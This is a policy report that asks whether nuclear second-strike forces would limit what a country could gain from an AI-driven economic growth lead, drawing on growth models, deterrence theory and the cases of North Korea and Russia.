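# Whether nuclear deterrence limits what a country can gain from an AI-driven growth lead

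## The question and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Since the early Cold War it has let countries hold off rivals with bigger economies and stronger conventional armies. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently asked whether a poorer rival's nuclear weapons would still protect it if AI made one country vastly richer than every other, and what exactly those weapons would protect.

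Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. It uses AGI to design factories, run laboratories and direct robots, and some years later its output is fifty times its rival's. In this report, the richer country is the leader, the poorer one is the lagging state, and the leader's large and widening advantage in output and industrial capacity is a growth lead. If the lagging state spends 5 percent of its output on its armed forces, the leader can match that budget with a tenth of 1 percent of its own output. The lagging state would almost certainly lose a long war fought with aircraft and drones. But it still has nuclear missiles on submarines at sea and on trucks, and enough of them would survive an attack to destroy the leader's main cities. The question is what the leader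 can make the lagging state do under these conditions.

A milder version of this case already exists. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States lacks leverage on issues that Russians care about enough to risk nuclear escalation. Most writing on AI and military power ignores whether the same would hold with an economic lead of fifty to one. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) called this omission a mistake.

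### The vocabulary of deterrence

In the strict sense, deterrence means using a threat to prevent an act. Compellence means using a threat to force one, such as getting a rival to hand over a province or shut down a laboratory. A lagging state needs deterrence to keep what it has, but it needs compellence to get a share of the leader's new wealth.

A state may decide not to attack because it expects to fail, or because it expects to lose more than it would gain. The lagging state, with a fiftieth of its rival's output, can't count on defeating an invasion, so it has to rely on threatening losses that outweigh the gains. That requires a second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation after suffering a nuclear attack. Only weapons that would still work after the attack count towards it. The attacker's leader judges how much damage is unacceptable, and a new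 leader might judge differently.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, distinguished three ways to take away a country's second-strike capability. First, an attacker can launch a counterforce strike, which is meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Strategists call one that destroys every weapon a "splendid first strike". Second, the attacker can cut the networks that carry launch orders, so that the surviving weapons never receive one. Third, it can build missile defences, which use sensors and interceptors to destroy warheads in flight.

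Missile defence and counterforce complement each other. A shield that would fail against a full salvo might stop the few missiles left after a first strike, which is one reason governments object to shields that their owners describe as purely defensive. In May 2026 Russia and China jointly said that Golden Dome, the missile shield planned by President Trump, threatened strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

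The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. By that definition, a leading country whose rival can still destroy its cities does not yet have one, at least over that rival, however rich the leading country has become.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Governments base their weapons in four main ways, and each way fails differently.

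Submarines are the hardest to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern boats are very quiet. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because they have such trouble detecting each other. He also said that a single boat can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one boat has probably failed. Submarines in port lack this protection, so a navy has to keep some at sea.

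Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Crews hide these mobile launchers under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move them often. Launchers still parked in their garrisons are exposed because their location is known. American governments judged it politically impossible to drive nuclear weapons along public roads.

Most American land-based missiles sit in silos, underground concrete shafts that never move and that satellites can photograph. The concrete protects a missile against anything but an accurate hit, and having many silos forces an attacker to use many warheads. That protection weakened once states learned to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that one such missile can destroy the contents of up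 to ten silos. Russia and the United States have responded for decades by keeping missiles on high alert so that they could launch them before incoming warheads landed, which works only if someone makes the right decision within minutes. China is now developing a similar posture.

Bombers are the most vulnerable while they are on the ground. Crews protect them by taking off on warning of an attack, and their government can still call them back, which it can't do with a missile. Spreading the aircraft over more airfields also helps, and the American modernisation programme will raise the number of bases for nuclear-capable bombers from three to five.

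Several states combine these methods. An attacker then has to solve several unrelated problems and make all the solutions work at nearly the same time, without being able to rehearse the whole attack.

### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The table shows their main force types and estimates of their warheads at the beginning of 2026. The estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. "Deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes warheads in storage, and the total inventory includes both of these plus retired warheads that await dismantling.

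| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Main means of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Silo missiles, submarines, bombers |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | Submarines, fighter aircraft |
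| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | Submarines |
| India | few, if any | 190 | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Land-based missiles |
| World | about 4,012 | about 9,745 | about 12,187 | |

The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert. These figures match those of the Federation of American Scientists, but largely the same people produce both, so the match doesn't independently confirm them. The estimates are also uncertain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, some 200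 more than the estimate in the table.

Warhead totals like these are a poor guide to how many would survive an attack. China has more intercontinental missile launchers than either Russia or the United States, but it stores the great majority of its warheads away from them. It may now deploy a few dozen, and it is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda interpret both as an effort to strengthen its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Britain has a little over a third as many warheads as China but keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times. Kristensen and colleagues record that it earlier cut each submarine's load from 48 warheads to 40. If that load still applies, about 40 warheads would survive a surprise attack on British bases. North Korea cannot protect its 60 or so warheads at sea in the same way, and it is much less clear how many would survive a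 determined American strike.

No treaty now limits any of this. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each, and let each side inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* he apparently never replied to the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry also ended the official declarations on which outside estimates were partly based.

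On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, in the first summit of the three, and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reported that they reached no concrete agreement on arms control. China still wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit. The European Council on Foreign Relations, in *From declaration to feasibility*, judged the declaration's language modest and considered an agreement to announce missile launches in advance one of the more feasible next steps. Neither a country that pulled far ahead in the next few years nor a rival trying to preserve its deterrent would therefore face a legal limit on the forces it could build.

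### Four things a lead might buy

"Winning" an AI race could mean several quite different things, and nuclear weapons bear on them unequally.

The leading state might want conquest, which means invading the lagging state, occupying it or replacing its government. It might instead want coercion on vital interests, where it leaves the lagging state in place but dictates to it on matters such as its borders, the survival of its regime or the existence of its arsenal. It might want only an advantage on lesser issues, such as wars between client states, disputed waters and influence in third countries. Or it might want a larger share of the growth frontier, meaning the resources and markets, such as those in space, that no state yet holds and that future growth would come from.

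A country can take the growth frontier without taking anything from anyone else. In the two-country case, the lagging state's share of combined output falls from half to about 2 percent, though it may lose no factories or territory.

A nuclear threat deters only if the other side believes it. When two states can destroy each other, a state that carries out such a threat accepts at least a serious risk of its own destruction. Others may believe it would do that to defend its capital city, but they would find it hard to believe over a fishing ground. Goldstein and Salib give the example of Ukraine, where American nuclear weapons did not stop the Russian invasion because the stakes for Americans were too low to justify risking a Russian counterstrike. They expect the same in the South China Sea if the United States loses the AGI race, because an American threat of nuclear war over Chinese expansion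 there would be hard to believe.

A secure nuclear arsenal might block conquest and most coercion over vital interests but do little to prevent coercion over lesser ones. Its effect on the growth frontier is the least clear, because the lagging state would have to threaten nuclear war over something it had never owned. The harm it feared would also come slowly, with no invasion to mark when to respond.

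### Why the answer matters for the AI race

Goldstein and Salib challenge the common view that the race to AGI is existential because the winner will rule the world. They argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, the danger is grave whoever wins, because nuclear states would take desperate steps to preserve their ability to retaliate, such as rigging arsenals to launch automatically. If those steps failed, the great powers would lose the fear of retaliation that has kept them from attacking one another.

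The answer affects how much risk a government should accept to come first. A government that expects to lose its independence if it comes second has a reason to skimp on safety testing, or even to attack a rival's data centres before the rival pulls ahead. Those risks seem much harder to justify if it would lose only influence abroad.

Deterrence could weaken without failing completely, so asking whether it holds or fails is useful only as a starting point. The leading country might expect to be able to destroy nine in ten of its rival's weapons, or the rival might be vulnerable for only a few months. Even if deterrence held, it would protect less than the argument seems to promise. Goldstein and Salib say that an America that lost the race could still defend its territory but would lose the power to police the globe. They do not discuss the growth frontier, where the leading country might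 gain most of what there is to gain without threatening anybody.

Researchers disagree about whether deterrence would hold. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AGI will not end the great powers' mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could find and disable a rival's arsenal. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, but suspect that nuclear weapons may be hard to interfere with because they are old and simple. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy say deterrence will keep limiting what even a dominant AI power can impose as long as its rivals can launch a second strike, but they acknowledge that very sudden progress could change this.

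Other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues see different dangers. Karl Mueller stresses that a leader's beliefs about AGI could lead to a preventive attack even if the feared capability never existed. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long, ambiguous approach to AGI in which governments misjudge one another. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is the speed of the race itself.

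## How far and how fast an AI-led economy could pull ahead

If two countries started with equal output and only one grew, that country would have to double its economy between five and six times to reach fifty times its rival's output. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, and their rivals have grown too, so the ratios between large economies have mostly changed slowly. AI could change these ratios faster if it made growth accelerate as an economy got larger, or if it let one country start growing very fast before the others.

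### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one after AGI. He calls his conclusions tentative.

In an ordinary economy, firms can build more factories but can't manufacture workers, so extra machines eventually stand idle. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can add labour by building chips and robots. The new labour produces more output, which pays for still more labour. Davidson expects this loop, together with older ones such as richer countries funding more research, to make the growth rate itself rise, which he calls superexponential growth. Under exponential growth the rate stays constant, and a country with eight times Britain's output would still have eight times as much a century later if both grew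 at the same rate.

He illustrates the difference with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

If a country's growth rate equals k times its current output, its output after t years is Y0 / (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is its starting output and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If k is 0.001, an economy of 60 units starts out growing at 6 percent a year and an economy of 40 units at 4 percent. After 15 years, the first has 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 units and the second has 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100.

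| Years | Leader's output | Lagging state's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The lagging state's economy never shrinks, and by year 15 it is growing at 10 percent a year, faster than almost any country today. Its share of total output still falls to a seventh, and the ratio between the two economies passes fifty to one about eighteen months later. Shortly after that, the equation gives infinite output, so it can't describe a real economy for long. Shortages of energy or materials would slow growth before then, and the size of the gap would depend on how soon they did.

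### What the leader would have to prevent

The equation treats each country as isolated. Davidson's conclusion changes considerably when he considers countries trading with and copying one another.

If countries trade, the relevant size is that of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (This is roughly the result of multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now about one to three, by eight.) The United States and its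 allies together already produce more than half.

No country is self-sufficient, however. Making advanced chips requires firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines an isolated United States would have to reinvent. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If it hit both sides equally, the leader would keep its share, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about nineteen months. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten a break to bargain for terms that preserved its lead. All of this depends on the leader losing no more than the others, which is far from certain for a country that buys its lithography machines abroad.

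The objection that worries Davidson most is technological diffusion, the spread of new techniques to countries that did not invent them. Copying is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. A rival can also take apart any robot it manages to buy and study how it works.

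The leading country's own companies would also spread the technology for profit. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by, for example, selling a German manufacturer the expertise to build robots in its existing plants. If it refused, a competitor would probably make the sale. The robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that made America richer.

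Davidson also considers whether a bloc that outgrew everyone else would fear that half its members would later outgrow the other half. He doubts that this fear would deter a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country, whose government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks the likeliest version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try. (He treats a grab for resources in space as a separate route.)

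Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a path to a decisive strategic advantage that requires no aggression, and he explicitly sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily to prevent it. That omission is harder to accept given his condition that rivals be denied technology, because a rival would notice a coordinated campaign to do this and might well regard it as hostile. A nuclear-armed rival would still have its weapons after its share had fallen from 40 percent to 14 percent.

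### How fast automated industry could double

A country could also pull ahead by starting first, even if size gave it no advantage. The value of a head start depends on how quickly an automated economy can double.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into making more of the system itself. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry needs. Assuming no new technology beyond the automation itself, he calculated that output would double about once a year.

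The rate is so high because an automated economy would invest much more of its output. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment, since building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind Binder's essay, describes an automated economy in which machinery rises from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to nearly 20 percent.

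The series also shows how much each complication slows growth. If plants run day and night except for maintenance and robots cost $30,000 each, output doubles in about ten and a half months. Costlier mining and energy lengthen that to a year, and delays in building and installing equipment lengthen it to 14 months. If people also consume a substantial part of the output, doubling takes a little over two years.

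Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, expects much faster growth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he starts with how quickly equipment recoups the money or energy put into it. An AI chip with roughly the computing power of a human brain costs about $30,000, which a skilled worker on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. Solar panels in very sunny places return the energy used to make them in about eight months, and he expects better solar technology to cut the doubling time for energy to about a month. When the interviewer objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, Shulman replied that much of the delay comes from gathering food and learning. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks, and a trained AI can be copied without repeating the training.

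Payback times are a weak guide to how fast an entire economy can grow. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy he describes still takes about a year to double because it must also reproduce its buildings, metalworks and power stations. Shulman's solar figures bear more directly on the parts that are slow to reproduce, but his one-month estimate relies on inventions that nobody has made. Binder's estimate of one to two years is therefore better supported, while Shulman's shows how much faster growth physical limits may allow.

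The next table gives the leader's output as a multiple of its rival's, assuming the two economies begin at the same size, grow at the same constant rate and differ only in when that growth starts.

| Doubling time | 6-month head start | 1-year head start | 2-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096 | Earth's energy limits come first |

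A fifty-to-one lead takes a head start of nearly six years if economies double every year, but less than six months if they double every month. Faster growth also makes delays in diffusion matter more. If a rival needs a year to copy a new kind of factory, it falls only slightly behind when growth is slow, but at the fastest rate its economy becomes tiny relative to the leader's. Copying might speed up too, but probably only if the rival had AI nearly as good as the leader's.

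Growth would start slowly even if it later became fast. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder explains that the American economy now makes too little machinery and raw metal to switch to rapid growth immediately. He expects overall production to take several years to double, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in the next two. During the first doubling, a two-year head start would give a country only about 40 percent more electricity than its rival. A country could therefore have far better AI than its rival for some time before it had far more steel, missiles or ships.

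The description of Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That fits the past, when output took about 30 years to double and technology improved along with it. But an economy like the one Binder describes could double its output by building more copies of existing machines, which wouldn't necessarily give it such a technological lead.

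### Why most economists expect much less

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's well-known estimate that AI would add about 1 percent to American output over a decade, but objects that the estimate more or less assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. He thinks forecasts of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

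Economists also argue that when a product needs many steps, the slowest one limits how much a firm can make, so automating most of the steps may achieve little. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This assumes those workers could do the remaining task. If he is right, growth could stall at that point and a rival that had not automated could still be at a twenty-to-one disadvantage.

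Firms also take years to reorganise around a new technology, and governments may forbid some uses. Binder thinks such delays would postpone rapid growth but not prevent it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. The delays could still determine how unequal countries became. If regulation held back the leader for two years while a rival caught up, the leader would lose most of its head start.

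*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. Binder's calculations have since made the physical part of the case more precise, but have done less to clarify the rest. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

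### Where things stood in late 2026

The known gaps between AI developers are small by the standards of these scenarios. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. In an economy that doubled every year, a four-month lead would mean about a quarter more output. But that example is nearly two years old and concerns a single model. Governments can also interrupt the spread of models. Binder reports that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in 2026, because of its hacking abilities.

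A gap of a few months could widen if AI began to speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On the paper's rough estimates, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to accelerate in this way.

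The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that its models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, so productivity rose by an average of about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. But they also believe the gain per point is rising, so the latest points may have added more than the average. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

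Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress might be limited to a few fields. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at running a factory. The country with the best AI researchers might then gain little in industrial output.

National growth figures show no clear change so far. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI's measured contribution to output as small compared with its abilities. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

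National output statistics can give poor warning of progress in AI itself, because prices for a given level of ability fall almost as fast as use rises, so revenue grows much more slowly than use. Research quoted in *AI oversight is difficult*, an issue of the Import AI newsletter, put the AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025 and estimated that it was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. A lead in military production would be harder to miss, because it would require much more electricity, metal and machinery, which other governments can estimate without relying on the price of AI services.

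## Why a survivable arsenal can outweigh economic size

A lead in steel, electricity and machinery helps most in a war won by wearing down the enemy's armed forces. The side that produced more won both world wars this way. A nuclear-armed country can inflict terrible losses even while its army is losing, so a growth lead might give the leader much less advantage than one would expect from its output.

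### Hurting an enemy without defeating its army

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separated two uses of force. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants. Coercion threatens pain that the enemy can avoid by complying. An army is strong or weak only relative to the army it faces, so a country with fifty times as many tanks and aircraft can usually take what it wants by brute force. But one country's power to hurt doesn't cancel the other's. If two countries can each destroy the other's cities, the richer one gains little from being able to do so fifty times over. Its extra weapons make it safer only if they can destroy the other side's weapons before launch or stop them in flight.

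Until 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's forces before it could do decisive harm to the enemy's people. In the First World War, the German army could not coerce French civilians with bayonets until it had beaten the troops in its way. Germany's V-2 rockets flew over the Allied armies in 1944, but Schelling observes that the Germans had no payload terrible enough to make the rockets decisive. A nuclear warhead is terrible enough, so a country that has one and a missile to carry it can destroy an enemy city before winning a battle or even after losing one.

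Nuclear missiles let the losing side in a war wipe out its enemy's population within hours. Schelling thought that killing on this scale was already possible without them, but only for the victor. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he believed that the United States could have wiped out its population with bombs, blockade and disease, given enough time and persistence.

The power to hurt is also cheap. In the original preface to his book, reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling wrote that twenty billion dollars of nuclear arms could destroy more than the same amount of foreign investment could create. A lagging state therefore doesn't have to match its rival's spending. It needs a force of a certain absolute size, and if its economy hasn't shrunk, it can still afford the force it had before the leader pulled ahead. The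 leader's growth is a problem only if it raises the number or quality of weapons the lagging state needs.

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that once two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can win an all-out war in any useful sense, so military superiority loses most of its political value. He expected such states to avoid war with each other and to have few serious crises. He also expected the side defending the status quo to have the advantage, since governments usually care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

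### From a wrestling match to an auction

James Fearon applied this reasoning to AI in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He compares a conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win even if it cares less about the result. He likens a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or limited nuclear damage.

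In Fearon's auction, states bid by raising the risk of nuclear war, and a poor state can raise it as much as a rich one. Having fifty times as much money therefore doesn't let a state win almost everything, as it would in an ordinary auction. Suppose the leader's drones have destroyed most of the lagging state's air force. The lagging state can still send its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, put its submarines on alert or fire a single warhead at a military target. Each step raises the chance of a general nuclear war, and the leader must then decide whether its aims are worth the risk.

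Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other. He argues that this still would not give that country much ability to take over or coerce North Korea. He expects that any new ways AGI might offer to harm a population from a distance would not help much either. Nuclear weapons can already do nearly unlimited harm, so new methods would only add to the damage each side can threaten, unless one side could disarm the other or shield itself almost perfectly.

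He argues that nuclear weapons make a march on the enemy's capital very unlikely, but not that they make great-power war impossible. The danger of nuclear war remains, and it grows the more strongly both sides care about the issue. His examples are Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan.

### How much risk each side would run

A simple formula gives the highest bid a state should make. Suppose the leader demands that the lagging state replace its government. Each side can hold out or back down. Let W be the value a state puts on winning the dispute, B the value of backing down and D the value of disaster, meaning nuclear war. If the state holds out, nuclear war follows with probability p, and otherwise the other side gives way. Holding out is then worth (1 − p)W + pD on average. That equals the value of backing down when

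p = (W − B) / (W − D)

This probability is the state's critical risk. If the chance of nuclear war is any higher, the state does better to give way.

If the lagging state's regime wins, it only keeps what it already has, so W is 0. Its rulers rate backing down, which would end the regime, at −80 and nuclear war at −100. Their critical risk is therefore 80/100, or 80 percent. The leading state would gain 10 from winning and lose nothing by backing down, and it also rates nuclear war at −100. Its critical risk is 10/110, or about 9 percent. As the risk of nuclear war rises, the leading state should back down long before the regime does, even though it could win any conventional battle.

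The numbers are invented, and real governments could not measure them. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) pointed out that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art beyond the scope of logic. Each side must also guess the other's values. If the leader thinks the regime would accept exile and the regime thinks the leader is bluffing, both may keep bidding.

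The formula also models a crisis as a single gamble, but crises tend to come in stages. A leader with a critical risk of 9 percent should refuse a 14 percent chance of nuclear war. But it might accept a 5 percent chance three times in a row, for a combined risk of about 14 percent, because each time it expects the other side to give way next. So even a cautious leader that would lose the auction could run a high risk of nuclear war before giving up.

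### Where economic output enters the formula

Greater output changes the leader's critical risk only if it changes one of the three values relative to the others, as the table shows. If the leader becomes fifty times richer and every outcome matters fifty times as much to it, its critical risk stays the same.

| Case | W | B | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, as above | 10 | 0 | −100 | 9% |
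| Leader for which everything matters fifty times as much | 500 | 0 | −5,000 | 9% |
| Leader that halves the damage it expects | 10 | 0 | −50 | 17% |
| Leader that cuts expected damage by nine tenths | 10 | 0 | −10 | 50% |
| Leader that values the prize ten times as much | 100 | 0 | −100 | 50% |
| Lagging regime, as above | 0 | −80 | −100 | 80% |
| Lagging regime with an offer of safety and money | 0 | −10 | −100 | 10% |

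The most obvious use of wealth is to reduce D, by building missile defences or forces that could destroy the lagging state's weapons. To match the regime's 80 percent, the leader would have to cut the damage it expected from 100 to 2.5. Powell (2003) reached a similar conclusion about American missile defence in crises with small nuclear states. He found that it would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action and make its opponent more likely to back down, but that these effects would be modest unless the defences were very good. Anything short of extremely effective defences would probably raise the risk of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States. Even if a country doesn't overestimate its defences, having some protection gives it reason to push harder in a crisis, and the added risk may outweigh the protection.

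Growth could also raise W. A leader with vast numbers of idle machines might highly value a neighbour's minerals or coastline. But it might equally be able to make or buy everything the neighbour had. With damage at 100, the leader would need to value the prize at 400, forty times as much as in the first row, to match the regime's willingness to take risks.

A rich country might do better to make surrender less painful. If it could promise the rulers a safe retirement and their people a share of its wealth, their loss from backing down might fall from 80 to 10, and their critical risk would fall to about the same level as the rich country's. For a country with fifty times the output, the money would be trivial. But the rulers would have to believe the promise. Schelling observed that a threat coerces only if the victim expects to be spared if it complies, and a regime that had handed over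 its weapons could do little if the rich country broke its promise. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Eight years later, rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed him.

Conventional strength may also matter in a way the formula leaves out. In standard accounts of brinkmanship, or deliberately raising a shared risk of war, the military balance plays almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, noted that this is largely an assumption and doesn't fit crises in which governments seem to have traded power against risk. A government that sends a larger force improves its chance of winning the fighting but may also make nuclear escalation more likely. After adding this trade-off to the usual model, Powell found that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is likely to be the more determined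 side.

If Powell is right, a growth lead should be worth most in disputes the lagging state cares little about, because the leading state could use its large forces without much fear of provoking a nuclear response. Against a regime fighting to survive, the leading state would have reason to hold back much of that force.

### North Korea and Russia

North Korea is the most extreme real case. Sam Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, a gap twenty times wider than the fifty-to-one lead. Fearon notes that North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of that of the United States. He thinks such a country would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power had committed to protecting it, but that North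 Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion without such an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell how much of North Korea's resistance to pressure comes from its warheads. Nobody invaded the country in the 53 years between the armistice that stopped the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. It also has a treaty with China and many guns and rockets within range of Seoul, and Fearon himself notes how exposed that city is to conventional bombardment. Rich countries also fail to get their way against poor ones that have no nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy mentions the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had an overwhelming technological advantage.

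Those defeats differ from the North Korean case because they began with successful invasions. The Taliban could not keep American forces out of Afghanistan in 2001, and Saddam Hussein could not keep them out of Iraq in 2003. Both lost power within weeks, whatever trouble the occupiers had later. Nuclear weapons plausibly help most at this first stage, by making an invasion too dangerous to start. North Korea might even be getting this protection from a force that a determined attack could largely destroy. If so, some uncertainty about whether the force would survive is enough to deter an attack.

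Nobody seriously doubts that many of Russia's weapons would survive an attack, but its fifteenfold economic gap with the United States is well short of fifty to one. The Soviet Union also built much of the arsenal when its economy was much closer in size to America's, so Russia's case shows that a large deterrent can outlast a steep relative decline. During the war in Ukraine, the United States and its allies sent weapons and money and imposed heavy sanctions, but did not send their own armies to fight the Russians. Winter-Levy calls the record of using sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns to coerce nuclear-armed states extremely mixed at best.

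The cases of North Korea and Russia support the claim that a large economic gap is not enough for conquest while a deterrent works. They are much weaker evidence about whether the deterrent would keep working, because neither country has faced a rival that was doubling its economy every year or two and could spend the proceeds on finding its submarines.

### Did nuclear weapons really end the competition?

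Even after each could destroy the other, the United States and the Soviet Union spent another two decades or more building more accurate missiles, hunting each other's submarines and competing for allies. This continued rivalry is hard to explain if secure arsenals make superiority worthless.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that this behaviour made sense. They accept that nuclear weapons are powerful deterrents, but argue that a secure arsenal is harder to build than Jervis's followers suppose and that an enemy with better technology can make it insecure again. A government that understands this will keep watching the balance of power and will want the industry and allies to compete if the balance shifts. Lieber and Press expect better sensors and more accurate weapons to make this a bigger problem in this century.

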